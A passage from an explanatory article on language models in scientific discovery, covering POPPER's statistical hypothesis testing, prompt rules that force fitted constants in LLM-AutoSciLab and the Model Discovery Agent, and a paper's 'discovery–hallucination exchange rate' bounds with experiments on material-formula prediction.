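In the six fields, using e-values instead of Fisher's method prevented about 21 false positives per 100 false hypotheses but missed about 10 more true hypotheses per 100. For interleukin-2, it prevented 18 and missed 22 more. The additional misses are unsurprising, because a single test can reach a product of 10 on its own only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less.

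A test with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent can accept more false hypotheses than true ones if most of the hypotheses it tests are false. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At the rates for the six fields, POPPER would accept 64 of the true hypotheses and 93 of the 900 false ones. Users who generate hypotheses in bulk need a much stricter threshold, which will make them miss more true ones.

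The guarantee also depends on how the language model designs and runs the tests. Every tested consequence must follow if there is no effect, which is why POPPER includes a relevance check. The choice of test must not depend on the data the test will use. The p-values must also be valid, and weaker models failed to produce valid ones. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. Misinterpreting a p-value was the most common cause of errors, at 36 per cent.

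POPPER addresses only part of the problem of finding laws. It can reject the claim that a pendulum's period is unrelated to its length, but that test wouldn't show whether the period increases linearly with the length or with its square root.

### Instructions about constants and evidence

A prompt can also forbid the model from filling in numbers from memory. The prompt of an earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, printed in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), requires the model to write every unknown number, including exponents, as a free constant. When GPT-4.1 studied the altered law of gravity, it submitted the textbook exponent of 2 although its measurements implied 1.5. Under this rule, it would have had to write F = C₀m₁m₂/r^C₁, and a fitting program would have set C₁ to about 1.5.

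The rule has a drawback when the textbook value is right. The shortest and longest of the four pendulums give an exponent of 0.5015, with an uncertainty of about 0.005, and someone still has to decide whether to report that as ½. Under a strict judge such as NewtonBench's, a model that doesn't round its fitted exponents can lose credit for a law it has found.

The same prompt partly undoes the rule with an instruction to try e (2.71828…) as the exact value when a fitted exponent is near 2.72. But the true exponent may equally well be 2.7, and the data usually can't support the claim that it is e.

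Free exponents also don't prevent a wrong structure. Murphy compares LLM-AutoSciLab with a newer system, the Model Discovery Agent, on simulated enzyme reactions. In one reaction, the true rate depends only on the amount of enzyme and the concentration of the substance it acts on. After 15 experiments, LLM-AutoSciLab's formula gave three irrelevant concentrations exponents of nearly zero, but it gave temperature an exponent of 0.275. Going from 300 to 310 kelvin would change the predicted rate by less than 1 per cent, so the formula passed the accuracy test despite its invented dependence on temperature.

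In another reaction, the rate levels off as the concentration rises, which a product of powers can't express. LLM-AutoSciLab still fitted such a product, with temperature raised to the power 25.8, and failed. The Model Discovery Agent found the true law and passed, but it multiplied the law by three extra factors.

There is no evidence that the free-constant rule itself helps. Murphy's two systems also differ in how they search for formulas, choose experiments and weigh candidates, so comparing them can't isolate the rule's effect. Running the same system on the same altered laws with and without the rule would show whether it helps.

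There is equally little evidence that asking a model to cite the observation behind each claim reduces invention. The agents in the simulated rooms with altered physics had to do this, and the judge model still rejected 36 per cent of their reports on the ordinary room. The request therefore doesn't prevent invention, but it may reduce it, and it makes false claims easier to check.

### Must a model that discovers also invent?

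*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) argues that some invention is unavoidable. It builds on a result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about facts that follow no pattern, such as the year a novel came out. If many such facts appear only once in the training data, many more probably don't appear at all. A model whose probabilities match the frequency of such facts will sometimes state one it has never seen, and nearly all of those statements will be false.

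Uzunoglu and colleagues add a *frontier* of new statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. They assume that each statement on the frontier has a probability of being true between two limits, α and β. It follows that

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries ÷ expected false statements ≤ β/(1 − β),

counting only statements on the frontier. They call this the *discovery–hallucination exchange rate*. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model can expect one false statement for each discovery. If the probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.6, it can expect between one discovery per four false statements and three discoveries per two.

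If each of a model's claims is 30 per cent likely to be true, about 30 per cent of them will be true. This doesn't force the model to invent anything, because it can decline to make the claims.

The main bound limits how much a model can discover. The expected probability that it states a new truth is at most about

β × (share of training facts seen exactly once + calibration error + sampling error).

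Calibration error is how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. Sampling error shrinks as the training set grows. If β is 0.5, a fifth of the facts are seen once, the calibration error is 0.05 and there are 10,000 training documents, the limit is about 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A matching lower bound also rises with the share of facts seen once.

These bounds need strong assumptions: each training document contains exactly one statement, all of those statements are true, and there are vastly more possible false statements than true ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

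To test the theory, they trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many were the only example with their combination of elements. The models found more of the test materials when more of the training examples were unique in this way. The same happened when the models predicted changes to DNA sequences.

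In a test on unseen materials from the same database as the training data, gpt-oss-20b also produced more false formulas as it made more discoveries, as the theory predicts. Training on the same examples three or five times removed the link between one-off examples and discovery. The experiments only loosely match the theory, though, because they count combinations of elements that appear once, while the theory counts individual facts. For example, water and hydrogen peroxide are different materials but the same combination of elements.

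The theory covers claims that a model generates from its training data, so it doesn't directly apply to laws inferred from supplied observations. Its probabilities depend only on the training data, not on readings in the prompt or experiments that the model can run. But new observations can greatly change how probable a claim is, as GPT-4.1's readings should have done for the exponent in the altered law of gravity.

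The exchange rate arithmetic does apply when several laws fit the observations. If a quadratic and an exponential fit the carbon dioxide record equally well and are equally plausible, a model that always picks one will be wrong half the time. It can instead report both, or look for evidence that distinguishes them, such as the ice-core record.
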